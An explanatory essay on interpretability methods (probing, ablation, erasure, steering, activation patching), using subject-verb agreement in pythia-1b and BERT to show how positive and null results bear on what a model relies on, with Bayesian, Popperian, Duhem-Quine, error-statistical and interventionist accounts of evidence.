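# What positive and negative results in interpretability experiments show about what a model relies on

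## What does it mean to say that a model relies on something?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Designers choose the network's architecture and training data, but training sets its parameters, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what the resulting computation does. Researchers therefore run experiments to find out. They try to read a piece of information from the network's internal states. They also switch off parts of the network, or delete or change the information, and observe how the output changes. Much of this work aims to show that the network relies on a particular part or piece of information when it produces a given behaviour.

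Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test case. An English present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number, so "the key to the cabinet" continues with "is" and "the keys to the cabinet" with "are". The nearest noun, "cabinet", doesn't determine the verb. *Under the Hood* (2018), an early study of agreement in language models, says that to handle such sentences a model has to detect the subject's number, store it across the intervening words, and match the right noun to the right verb.

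### One sentence inside a language model

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The small open model pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, has 16 layers, and each token's vector has 2,048 entries. For a given input, the vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, as are the vectors that the parts of a layer produce along the way.

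Each layer adds to the vectors it receives and does not overwrite them, so every position carries a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update for one layer in two steps (leaving out a rescaling operation):

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

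The final state is therefore the sum of the original token vector and every later contribution. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a single number and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. The attention block moves information between positions. It has several parallel heads, eight per layer in pythia-1b. Each head assigns weights to the positions up to and including the current one, takes a weighted average of the states there, transforms it and adds the result at the current position. The subject's grammatical number enters at "key" and the model predicts the verb at "cabinet", so at least one head must move that information there.

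*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces that route in pythia-1b. In the fully trained model, ten neurons at the subject's position amplify the number signal, one head (number 7 in layer 13) carries most of it to the last position, and eight neurons there act on the choice of verb. Yao and colleagues measured agreement as the logarithm of the ratio of the correct verb's probability to the wrong verb's, averaged over many sentences. This agreement gap was 3.48 in the intact model, or odds of about 32 to 1 for the correct verb. Replacing the outputs of the 18 neurons and the head with their averages removed 78% of the gap. Other parts of the model also carry some of the signal, and Yao and colleagues do not present their circuit as complete.

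A direction is an axis through the space of activations. Each entry of an activation vector defines a direction, and so does any weighted combination of entries. An activation's position along a direction is the weighted sum of its entries. If plural subjects give high values on some axis and singular subjects give low ones, that axis encodes grammatical number. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a model has finitely many heads and neurons, which a researcher can test one by one, but infinitely many directions, so finding the relevant one takes a search that can itself go wrong.

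### Present, able to influence, relied on

Someone who reports that a model "represents" the number of the subject may mean any of three things.

The report may mean only that the information is present, so that one can work out from the activation at some position and layer whether the subject was singular or plural. Presence is a statistical relation between the activation and the input, and it implies nothing about later layers.

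It may mean that the activation is able to influence the output: if somebody changes it in the right way, "is" becomes "are".

Or it may mean that the model relies on the information, in that its ordinary computation of the verb depends on it. Reliance is about how the model works when nobody interferes with it, even though researchers usually have to interfere to find out. "Use" means the same as "rely on" here.

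Information can be present in a model's activations without the model relying on it there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes experiments on image models that count objects. In the last layer, classifiers could read the count with high accuracy from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, even though classifiers could recover little about the count there.

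The difference between influence and reliance is easier to overlook. Suppose a researcher takes the vector that the model's last step converts into a higher score for "are" and adds a large multiple of it after the second layer. The residual stream carries forward whatever one adds to it, so the researcher can reasonably expect "are" to become more probable. But the model may put nothing in that direction at that layer when it processes ordinary sentences. The edit would then show a path to the output without showing whether the model ever uses it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, conflates influence with reliance. It defines steerability as "whether the model uses this signal for decision-making", but measures it by injecting a value, such as a greater height for a mug, and checking whether the robot acts as if the mug were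 there. A higher reach would show that the injected value can affect how the robot reaches, but not whether its normal reach depends on that value.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have made similar distinctions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings of "representation" into states that carry information, states whose information is usable, and states that the system actually uses. Usability here concerns relevance and format. For example, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but a simple decoder can read it off only after much further processing. A state can be perfectly readable and still have no influence, because it may be connected to nothing.

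*Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes two criteria from the philosopher Harding that similarly separate having information from using it. Under Harding's use criterion, the system uses the information for a particular task, and a claim of reliance is incomplete unless it specifies that task. The claim also needs to specify a set of inputs, because a model may depend on an attention head for one kind of sentence and not for another. A model can also rely on something to a greater or lesser degree.

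### A head, a direction, a property

A model may rely on a component, a direction or a property. A component is a piece of the architecture, such as head 7 in layer 13. A direction is an axis in the activations at some place in the network. A property is a feature of the input, such as grammatical number. Evidence about one often doesn't apply to the others.

Behaviour alone can give strong evidence that a model relies on a property such as grammatical number. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model must use information about number somehow to solve the agreement task. Pythia-1b gives the right verb for both members of 94.8% of pairs like "the key/keys to the cabinet", which differ only in the subject's number. This result doesn't show which heads or directions the model uses. A model that had memorised a verb form for each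 singular and each plural noun would score just as well without having a common axis for number.

Yao and colleagues compared a component with a direction inside it. The output of head 7 has 256 dimensions, and they searched for the one direction that best controlled the verb. They then replaced different parts of the output with average values:

| Part of the head's output replaced | Agreement gap | Share of the gap lost |
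|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 0% |
| All 256 dimensions | 1.15 | 67% |
| The one direction | 1.01 | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | 3.64 | −4.5% |

Almost all of the head's contribution to agreement lies along one direction in its output, and removing the other 255 dimensions slightly increased the gap. An experiment on the whole head would have shown that the head matters, but not which part of its output carries the signal. An experiment on a direction among the other 255 would probably have shown no effect, even though the model relies on the head.

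Claims about components can also stop being true as training continues. At step 2,000 of 143,000, pythia-1b already got 99.0% of the pairs right, but two heads in layer 15 carried the signal. Head 7 of layer 13 became the most important only by step 18,000. The model relied on the subject's number at both stages but used different heads to carry it.

A model can also rely on a property without relying on a particular direction that encodes it. Lasri and colleagues studied BERT, an older model that fills in a blanked-out word from the words on both sides. They could read grammatical number from the activations of both nouns and verbs, but along different directions. Deleting the noun directions at the subject's position damaged subject-verb agreement, while deleting the verb directions there did no harm. A researcher who had tried only the verb directions might have concluded that BERT ignores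 the subject's number. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the general point that after one direction is deleted, the remaining directions may still encode the quantity, in which case the experiment has measured how much it disturbed one way of encoding it.

A search over components can likewise find nothing. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports no single circuit (a small subnetwork) whose removal substantially lowered subject-verb agreement, and suggests that several circuits may compute the subject's number redundantly.

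A model can also rely on information at one position in some sentences and at several positions in others. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) reversed the encoded number in BERT at the subject's position alone. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", where only "author" shows that the subject is singular, reversing it in the lower layers brought the share of correct verbs close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the reversal had no effect, because "admires" is singular too and BERT had spread the information over several positions.

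In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers should treat the choice of object as a hypothesis to test. They add that a component with a proven effect may still have any of several functions, so the effect alone does not show what the component computes.

### Five kinds of experiment

Every experiment described here compares a measurement with a control. A positive result means that the researchers found the effect they were looking for. A null result, or negative result, means that they could not distinguish any such effect from the control.

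Decoding tests whether a property is present in a model's activations. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the property from the activations. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a probe that labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb, preposition and so on. The result is positive if the probe does well on activations it was not trained on, which means that probes of that family can decode the property, and null if the probe does no better than its control.

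Ablation replaces a component's output, or the part of that output along one direction, with an uninformative value such as zero or an average. A positive result is a change in behaviour, usually a loss of performance. For example, replacing head 7's output with an average reduced pythia-1b's agreement gap by two thirds. In a null result, behaviour changes little or not at all.

Erasure edits a model's activations until a stated family of probes can no longer decode a given property. One way to do this is to delete the direction a probe has found, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probes fail. The result is positive if erasure impairs a behaviour that should depend on the property, and null if it doesn't.

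Steering adds a vector to the activations, or sets their value along a direction, to change behaviour. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) used English sentences to find a direction for grammatical number in one attention head of Google's Gemma 2B. Adding it made the model choose plural verbs after singular subjects in Spanish, and subtracting it did the reverse. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a related edit that reflects an activation to the opposite side of a grammatical number axis and produces ungrammatical verbs in running text. Steering gives a null result when it doesn't change behaviour as predicted, or changes it no more than comparable steering in an unrelated direction does.

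Activation patching replaces an activation on one input with its value on another. Yao and colleagues ran pythia-1b on sentences like "The key to the cabinet" but replaced head 7's output with its output on the version with "keys". Changing the subject itself moves the prediction gap from 3.48 to −3.48, and the patch alone moved it to −1.25, or 68% of the way. A null result would have left the gap at 3.48.

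Researchers often interpret these outcomes in terms of necessity and sufficiency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a cautious version of this reading, in which ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on a given range of inputs and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context. The text also warns that both can push a network off-distribution, outside the range of activations it produces on ordinary inputs.

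An experiment can find no effect even when the model relies on what is being tested. *Refit the Probe* says that ablations of a direction are usually reported as if an effect means reliance and no effect means none. Hao and Linzen's experiments on BERT show the problem with this. When they reversed the encoding of grammatical number at every position in layer 8, BERT went from choosing the correct verb 91.7% of the time to choosing the incorrect one 84.6% of the time, and they concluded that it uses a linear encoding of number. The same procedure changed nothing in layers 10 to 12. They suspected that they had looked in the wrong place, because they had derived their directions from the subject's position. When they used directions from the verb's position instead, accuracy in layer 12 fell to 7.6%.

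Their paper acknowledges that the method can show that BERT uses a linear encoding of some feature, but can never prove that BERT does not. With probes, the positive results are the doubtful ones. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats what a probe recovers as only an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use. Positive and negative results thus seem to carry unequal weight, and which carries more seems to depend on the kind of experiment.

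## Why can one outcome of a test be strong evidence and the other weak?

How far a result should change a researcher's mind depends on two rates: how often the experiment comes out positive when the model relies on the thing under test, and how often it comes out positive when the model doesn't. In symbols, with the bar meaning "given":

a = P(positive | reliance)

b = P(positive | no reliance)

Statisticians call *a* the test's power and *b* its false-positive rate. The test misses a fraction 1 − *a* of the cases in which the model relies on what is being tested.

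The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable that result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a positive result it is a/b. A null result has probability 1 − a under reliance and 1 − b without it, so its ratio is (1 − a)/(1 − b). Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the prior odds of reliance by the ratio for whichever result occurred. If p is the probability of reliance before the test, the probabilities afterwards are:

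P(reliance | positive) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

P(reliance | null) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and ratios of 12 and 1/12 are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. A positive result has a ratio of a/b, where a is the true positive rate and b is the false positive rate. It can be strong evidence only if b is small, because a cannot exceed 1. A null result has a ratio of (1 − a)/(1 − b), so it can be strong evidence only if a is close to 1. When a is greater than b, the positive result is the stronger evidence exactly when false positives are rarer than misses (b < 1 − a), because a/b − (1 − b)/(1 − a) has the same sign as (a − b)(1 − a − b).

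### An invented example

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model relies on a certain activation to represent whether the subject is singular or plural. The rates that follow are invented.

A probe succeeds in 95% of cases where the model relies on the activation. It also succeeds in 60% of cases where the model doesn't, because activations contain plenty of information that later layers don't use. An ablation changes behaviour in only 60% of cases where the model relies on the activation, since a spare copy of the information can make up for the loss. It also changes behaviour in 5% of cases where the model doesn't rely on the activation, because the removal sometimes disrupts something else.

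| Outcome | Probability if reliance | Probability if no reliance | Likelihood ratio | Belief moves from 0.50 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.61 |
| Probe fails | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Ablation has an effect | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Ablation has no effect | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

With these rates, the probe is mainly useful for ruling out reliance and the ablation for establishing it. This won't hold for every probe or ablation. For example, a probe too simple to read the model's encoding would have a lower a, so its failures would be weaker evidence against reliance.

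Unlike the likelihood ratios, the final probabilities depend on the prior. If the researcher had picked an attention head almost at random and given it a 5% chance of mattering, the same ablation effect would raise that chance only to 39%.

### The expected shifts balance

The law of total probability says that the prior is an average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how probable each result is:

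P(reliance) = P(positive) × P(reliance | positive) + P(null) × P(reliance | null)

An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences draws the consequence that the prior must lie between the two later beliefs. If a positive result would raise confidence, a null result has to lower it. Rearranging the equation shows by how much:

P(positive) × (rise after a positive) = P(null) × (fall after a null)

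Both sides equal p(1 − p)(a − b). In the example, the probe had a 77.5% overall chance of succeeding, which would raise belief by 0.11, and a 22.5% chance of failing, which would lower it by 0.39. Multiplying each chance by the size of its change in belief gives about 0.09. For the ablation, an effect had a 32.5% chance and would raise belief by 0.42, while no effect had a 67.5% chance and would lower it by 0.20, so each product is about 0.14.

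An outcome that was likely anyway should change our beliefs only a little. Treating a successful probe as a major finding while giving little weight to a failed one makes sense only if success was unlikely beforehand, which is often not true of probes.

### Popper on verification and falsification

In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) describes testing as deduction, in which scientists derive predictions from a theory and compare them with experiment. A failed prediction shows that the theory is false, while a successful one shows only that the theory has survived for now, though surviving severe tests "corroborates" it. Popper argues that this asymmetry comes from the form of universal statements, since no collection of particular observations entails a universal law, but a single contrary observation contradicts it.

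This is a limiting case of the calculation with two rates. If a law guarantees its predictions, a = 1, so a failed prediction has a likelihood ratio of zero and refutes the law. A successful prediction has a ratio of 1/b, which is finite if the prediction could have come true without the law. Bold predictions, which would probably fail if the law were false, have a small b, so their success is stronger evidence. That agrees with Popper's remark that a law has more content the more it prohibits. But Popper would reject the rest of the calculation, because he denied that successful tests make a theory even probable.

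Claims of reliance rarely have a = 1, and some have the opposite logical form. For example, "BERT uses some linear encoding of number in this layer" asserts that something exists. One well-controlled success can establish this claim, but failures with particular directions can't rule it out, because infinitely many other directions remain untried. Hao and Linzen acknowledged this limit in their method. Popper's logic is sound, but for a claim like this one it makes a positive result stronger evidence than a negative one.

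### Duhem and Quine on where to put the blame

Popper's argument assumes that a failed prediction counts against the theory under test. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argues that in physics it counts only against the whole group of assumptions used to make the prediction. He gives the example of the physicist Neumann, who proposed that polarised light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarisation. Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam meeting its own reflection under certain conditions should produce light and dark bands. He found none and rejected Neumann's proposal. But the prediction also depended on the assumption that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's proposal by assuming that intensity depends on potential energy instead.

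Duhem allowed that younger sciences have a simpler logic, and his example from physiology resembles an ablation. A physiologist believes that the anterior roots of a spinal nerve carry movement and the posterior roots carry sensation. If this is right, cutting an anterior root should stop the affected part of the body from moving but leave it able to feel. Duhem added that even physiologists, when they use instruments, trust the physics behind those instruments.

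Ablating a head in a language model involves further assumptions: that the replacement value contains no information about number, that no other part of the network compensates for the loss, and that the behavioural measure is sensitive enough. Let A mean that all three hold. Suppose, for simplicity, that if the model relies on the head, the ablation always has an effect when A is true and never has one when A is false. Then a is the probability of A. The invented ablation had a = 0.60, so there was a 40% chance that at least one of the assumptions was false.

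After a null result, belief in reliance falls from 0.50 to 0.30 and doubt about the instrument rises from 0.40 to 0.58, assuming that A is independent of reliance and doesn't affect the false-positive rate. If the researcher had started out 95% sure of the instrument, the same result would have cut belief in reliance to 0.05 and raised doubt about the instrument only from 0.05 to 0.10. As Duhem said, logic alone can't show which assumption is wrong, but researchers can use probability to divide their doubt among the assumptions according to how well they have checked each one.

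Duhem left it to "good sense" to divide the blame for a failed prediction between the hypothesis and the other assumptions behind the test. Biot defended the particle theory of light for years by adding corrections. He gave it up after Foucault showed that light travels faster in air than in water, although strict logic would have let him continue.

Quine took the argument further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Quine wrote that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body", and that we can keep any one of them by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, even if that means dismissing contrary evidence as hallucination. Quine also observed that people prefer revisions that disturb their other beliefs as little as possible. Popper had already conceded that it is logically possible to rescue a statement from contrary evidence, and answered with a rule of method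 that forbids such rescues.

The two-rate account needs a similar rule. If a researcher estimates a at 0.95, sees a null result and then decides that 0.60 was more realistic, the likelihood ratio changes from 0.05 to 0.42 (with b at 0.05), and the null result becomes much weaker evidence. Sometimes the lower estimate is the better one. Hao and Linzen suspected that they had taken their directions from the wrong position. Unlike an appeal to hallucination, this suspicion could be tested, and their second experiment supported it.

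### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

The search for intermediate fossils is a well-known case in which one outcome is stronger evidence than the other. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), Sober uses the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly finding or failing to find such fossils bears on whether two species share an ancestor.

A simplified version of the problem shows how the quality of a search matters. Suppose that intermediate forms certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, and existed with probability q if they don't. If they existed, a search finds a fossil with probability d. Then a = d and b = qd, and the ratios are:

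fossil found: d / qd = 1/q

no fossil found: (1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The chance of detection, d, cancels out of the likelihood ratio for a find but not for a failure. With q = 0.2 and d = 0.05, a find favours common ancestry by 5 to 1, while a failure has a ratio of 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way. Raising d to 0.95 leaves the ratio for a find at 5 to 1 but lowers the ratio for a failure to 0.06.

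A poor search for fossils can miss them but never reports one that isn't there, so finding a fossil is strong evidence that fossils are present, while finding none is only weak evidence that they are absent. Interpretability experiments follow this pattern only in part. A clumsy ablation can miss real reliance, but it can also damage a behaviour that doesn't rely on the ablated component, which makes positive results weaker evidence too.

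In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absent evidence counts only when it was highly expected. Researchers who study the deep past regularly reason from absence, though they usually had little chance of finding anything. Brewer argues instead that such appeals are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary assumptions. Hao and Linzen's second experiment is a fair example of that use. But the objection applies to a version of the probabilistic view with a threshold. On the two-rate account, a null result is evidence of absence whenever a exceeds b, even slightly, and a weak null result can still be a good reason to check the instrument.

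### Mayo's severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo turned Popper's idea of a severe test into a statistical requirement. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) requires that the data agree with the hypothesis and that the hypothesis would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. The same standard applies to null results. According to Mayo (2004), a test indicates that an error is absent if it would very probably have detected the error had it been present.

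For a test with only two outcomes, the severity with which a claim passes is easy to calculate. A positive result supports reliance with severity 1 − b, the chance of a null if there were no reliance. A null result supports the absence of reliance with severity a, the chance of a positive if there were. The invented probe and ablation compare as follows:

| Outcome | Claim supported | Severity | Likelihood ratio in favour of the claim |
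|---|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | Reliance | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Probe fails | No reliance | 0.95 | 8 |
| Ablation has an effect | Reliance | 0.95 | 12 |
| Ablation has no effect | No reliance | 0.60 | 2.4 |

The same outcome of each test is stronger by both measures. The measures can still differ on how strong it is, because severity uses one rate at a time, while the likelihood ratio compares the two. If an ablation had an effect in 6% of cases of reliance and 5% of cases without it, a positive result would have severity 0.95 but a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which a Bayesian would call nearly uninformative. Mayo also requires the data to agree with the hypothesis, which excludes results that are no more probable under the hypothesis than without it. This result meets that requirement because 6% is higher than 5%.

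Severity is also deliberately defined without prior probability. In *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018), Mayo distinguishes a poorly tested claim from an improbable one. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they considered its existence well tested, around 2012. So an arbitrary head that passes the invented ablation has passed with severity 0.95, even though the probability that it matters is only 39%.

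### Where Bayesians and error statisticians disagree

Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, under which likelihood ratios contain all the evidence that the observed data provide. Error statisticians such as Mayo hold that the evidence also depends on what results the procedure would have given with other data, and therefore on how the researchers chose their hypothesis and when they stopped collecting data.

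Suppose a researcher ablates each of Pythia-1b's 128 attention heads in turn, with a false-positive rate of 5% and independent errors, and reports one that had an effect. Even if no head mattered, the search would produce at least one positive 99.9% of the time. An error statistician concludes that the claim to have found an important head has barely been tested. A Bayesian can reply that the reported head's own likelihood ratio is still 12, and that the low prior probability that an arbitrary head matters already keeps the conclusion cautious. That reply depends on someone actually using the prior. A reader who learns only that the search found something must also use the probability of that event, which is close to 1 whether or not any head matters.

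Mayo criticizes Bayes factor tests, which often report only the likelihood ratio of two statistical hypotheses. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers defend these tests. They accept that the ratio stays the same whether or not the test was severe, and propose a Bayesian definition of severity instead. Mayo disputes their defence and recommends that researchers report severity alongside the Bayes factor.

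Mayo also objects that both hypotheses may be false. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so gives "90% of swans are white" an infinite advantage over it, though it hardly tests the 90% figure. Duhem had similarly argued that refuting the particle theory of light did not prove the wave theory, because a third theory could be true.

The two-rate account avoids this mistake only if b covers every way the model might not rely on the component. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ablating an idle head changes behaviour 1% of the time, while ablating a head that does an unrelated job changes it 80% of the time. A researcher who considers only idle heads as the alternative gets a likelihood ratio of 60. If 5% of the heads that don't carry number do unrelated jobs, b is about 0.05 and the ratio is 12. If 30% do, b is about 0.25 and the ratio is 2.4.

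*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity does not converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for passing depends on the sample size. For a single planned ablation, however, both schools need estimates of the same two rates.

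## What does an intervention show about causes?

An experiment's power and false-positive rate depend on the network's wiring and on exactly what the experimenter changes. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, covers both. In a standard example from that field, low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms. A low reading therefore predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down would not cause one.

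### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions about association are about what we can infer about one variable by only observing another. Questions about intervention are about what would happen to one variable if we set the other. Counterfactual questions are about whether a single case that has already occurred would have turned out differently if something about it had been different.

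Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x. For the barometer:

P(storm | reading is low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading is low)) = P(storm)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the difference using Pearl's account, which describes a system by a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable's value in terms of its direct causes. An intervention on X replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Once somebody sets the needle by hand, its position no longer depends on the pressure or predicts anything.

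A neural network already has this form. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small one, with input X, hidden activations H₁ and H₂, and output Y, as:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Setting a neuron in H₂ to zero is a hard intervention, which replaces a value outright. A soft intervention, such as adding a steering vector, changes the rule that computes the value, so the value can still vary with the input. This network is deterministic, so the input and the edit determine every activation and the output. Researchers can also run the same input with and without the edit, which no medical trial can do with a patient.

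Probing shows only association. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. This might work with good enough instruments, but it wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

Researchers usually report the average effect of an intervention, such as ablation, steering or patching, over many inputs. This average can hide effects on individual inputs. Suppose a model refuses 50 out of 100 prompts, and an edit makes it comply with those 50 and refuse the other 50. The refusal rate is still 50%, although the edit changed the response to every prompt.

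### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions. In Millière and Buckner's summary, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. One clean success can therefore establish that X is a direct cause of Y, but failed interventions can't rule it out. The same is true of the claim that BERT uses some linear encoding of number.

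Not every way of changing X counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervention I on X has to meet four conditions:

1. I takes complete control of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
2. I doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because they expect the pill to help.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set the needle breaks this one.
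4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet in a neural network. Replacing an activation meets the first, though adding a vector to it doesn't. Running the same inputs with and without the edit meets the third. The second and fourth are harder to meet because a single activation usually carries information about many things at once.

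### Edits that change several things at once

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target. Setting someone's total cholesterol is an example, because the total includes both HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that low HDL with high LDL can give the same total as medium amounts of both. Setting the total to a given level could therefore mean several manipulations with different effects on the heart. The article follows Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* in calling such a manipulation ambiguous. It notes that the ambiguity remains even without confounding or random error, so collecting more data wouldn't remove it.

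An activation can be ambiguous in the same way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing an activation can remove all of this information, and losing any of it could worsen the answer. If the target was the landmark, the edit also affected the output through the language, which breaks Woodward's second and fourth conditions. This makes false positives more likely, and misses too, since two side effects can offset each other as HDL and LDL do.

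Patching allows a narrower edit, such as changing only the landmark with an activation from "The Louvre is in", or only the language with one from the Italian sentence about the Colosseum. However, it can detect only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will not find a component that represents only that the answer is a country.

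Some edits are fat-handed because their target is made of parts. For example, changing the output of head 7 in pythia-1b always changes some of its 256 dimensions. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handed interventions to explain how mechanisms and their parts can be related without one level causing the other. Likewise, the number direction is part of head 7's output, so the head and the direction are not competing causes of the verb. Yao and colleagues could ask which dimensions accounted for the head's effect, but not whether the head or the direction was the true cause.

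Even an edit that meets all four conditions can mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed in theory and in experiments that common interventions often push activations off-distribution. Sometimes this is harmless, because the activations move only in ways that don't affect behaviour. In what they call pernicious cases, the edit switches on pathways that are normally dormant, and some patches along a single direction have misled researchers this way. The edited activation does cause the new behaviour, which satisfies Woodward's definition, but the result doesn't show that the model relies on that activation when it runs unedited.

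### Matching the claim to the experiment

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often make claims at a higher level than their evidence. They ask researchers to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly, such as the change in a model's refusal rate when an activation is set to a given value. The intervention class is the set of manipulations needed to estimate it. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. For example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, are in the same equivalence class for someone who can only look at them and weigh them, but not for someone with a magnet.

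The paper's main example is a model that refuses some requests and complies with others:

| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result extends to new jailbreaks |
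| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, which change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have done so in this run | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

If patching a set of components changes a model's output, that patch is sufficient to shift the model's behaviour, but patching another set might do the same. Calling the first set "the mechanism" implies that it is the only one, which the experiment didn't test. Similarly, a steering vector that reliably makes a model more polite shows that politeness can be controlled, but the vector may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take.

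To see how common such gaps are, Joshi and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the claims with valid scores, 53.5% could be read as making a higher-level claim than the method could support. The figure fell to 47.0% when they excused cases that depended only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Seven language models agreed on the level of the claims less often than the threshold set in advance required, and the audit ignored hedges. It is therefore better evidence about how readers might interpret these papers than about what their authors believed.

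The paper is arguably too strict about necessity. It places "this component was necessary" at the counterfactual level and argues that patching alone can't establish it, because a counterfactual needs a structural model specifying what stays fixed. But for a statement about an activation, the network itself can serve as that model. Rerunning the same input with a different activation, and with the same random seed if the model samples its words, shows what that run would have produced. The objection is stronger for statements about concepts. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" doesn't specify which activations would have been different, so it is as ambiguous as an instruction to change somebody's total cholesterol.

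### Causes that make no difference

So far the danger has mostly been that an edit changes a model's behaviour even though the model doesn't rely on what was edited. A clean edit to a real cause can also leave the behaviour unchanged.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed that event E causally depends on event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has largely assumed this theory. An ablation tests the second condition by removing C and checking whether E still happens.

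The test fails when an effect has two causes, each sufficient by itself. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the shattering depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The test also fails in cases of pre-emption, where a backup would produce the effect if the actual cause were removed. For example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown.

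Mueller says that simple ablations would find the first cause in a case of pre-emption and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, as seems to happen in the language models where researchers have seen such self-repair. If the backup made up for all of the loss, simple ablations would miss the first cause too.

Lewis recognised that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, and allowed a chain of dependences to connect cause and effect. Chains create a different problem, as an example from the philosopher Ned Hall shows. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, so the chain makes the boulder a cause of the survival, even though the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

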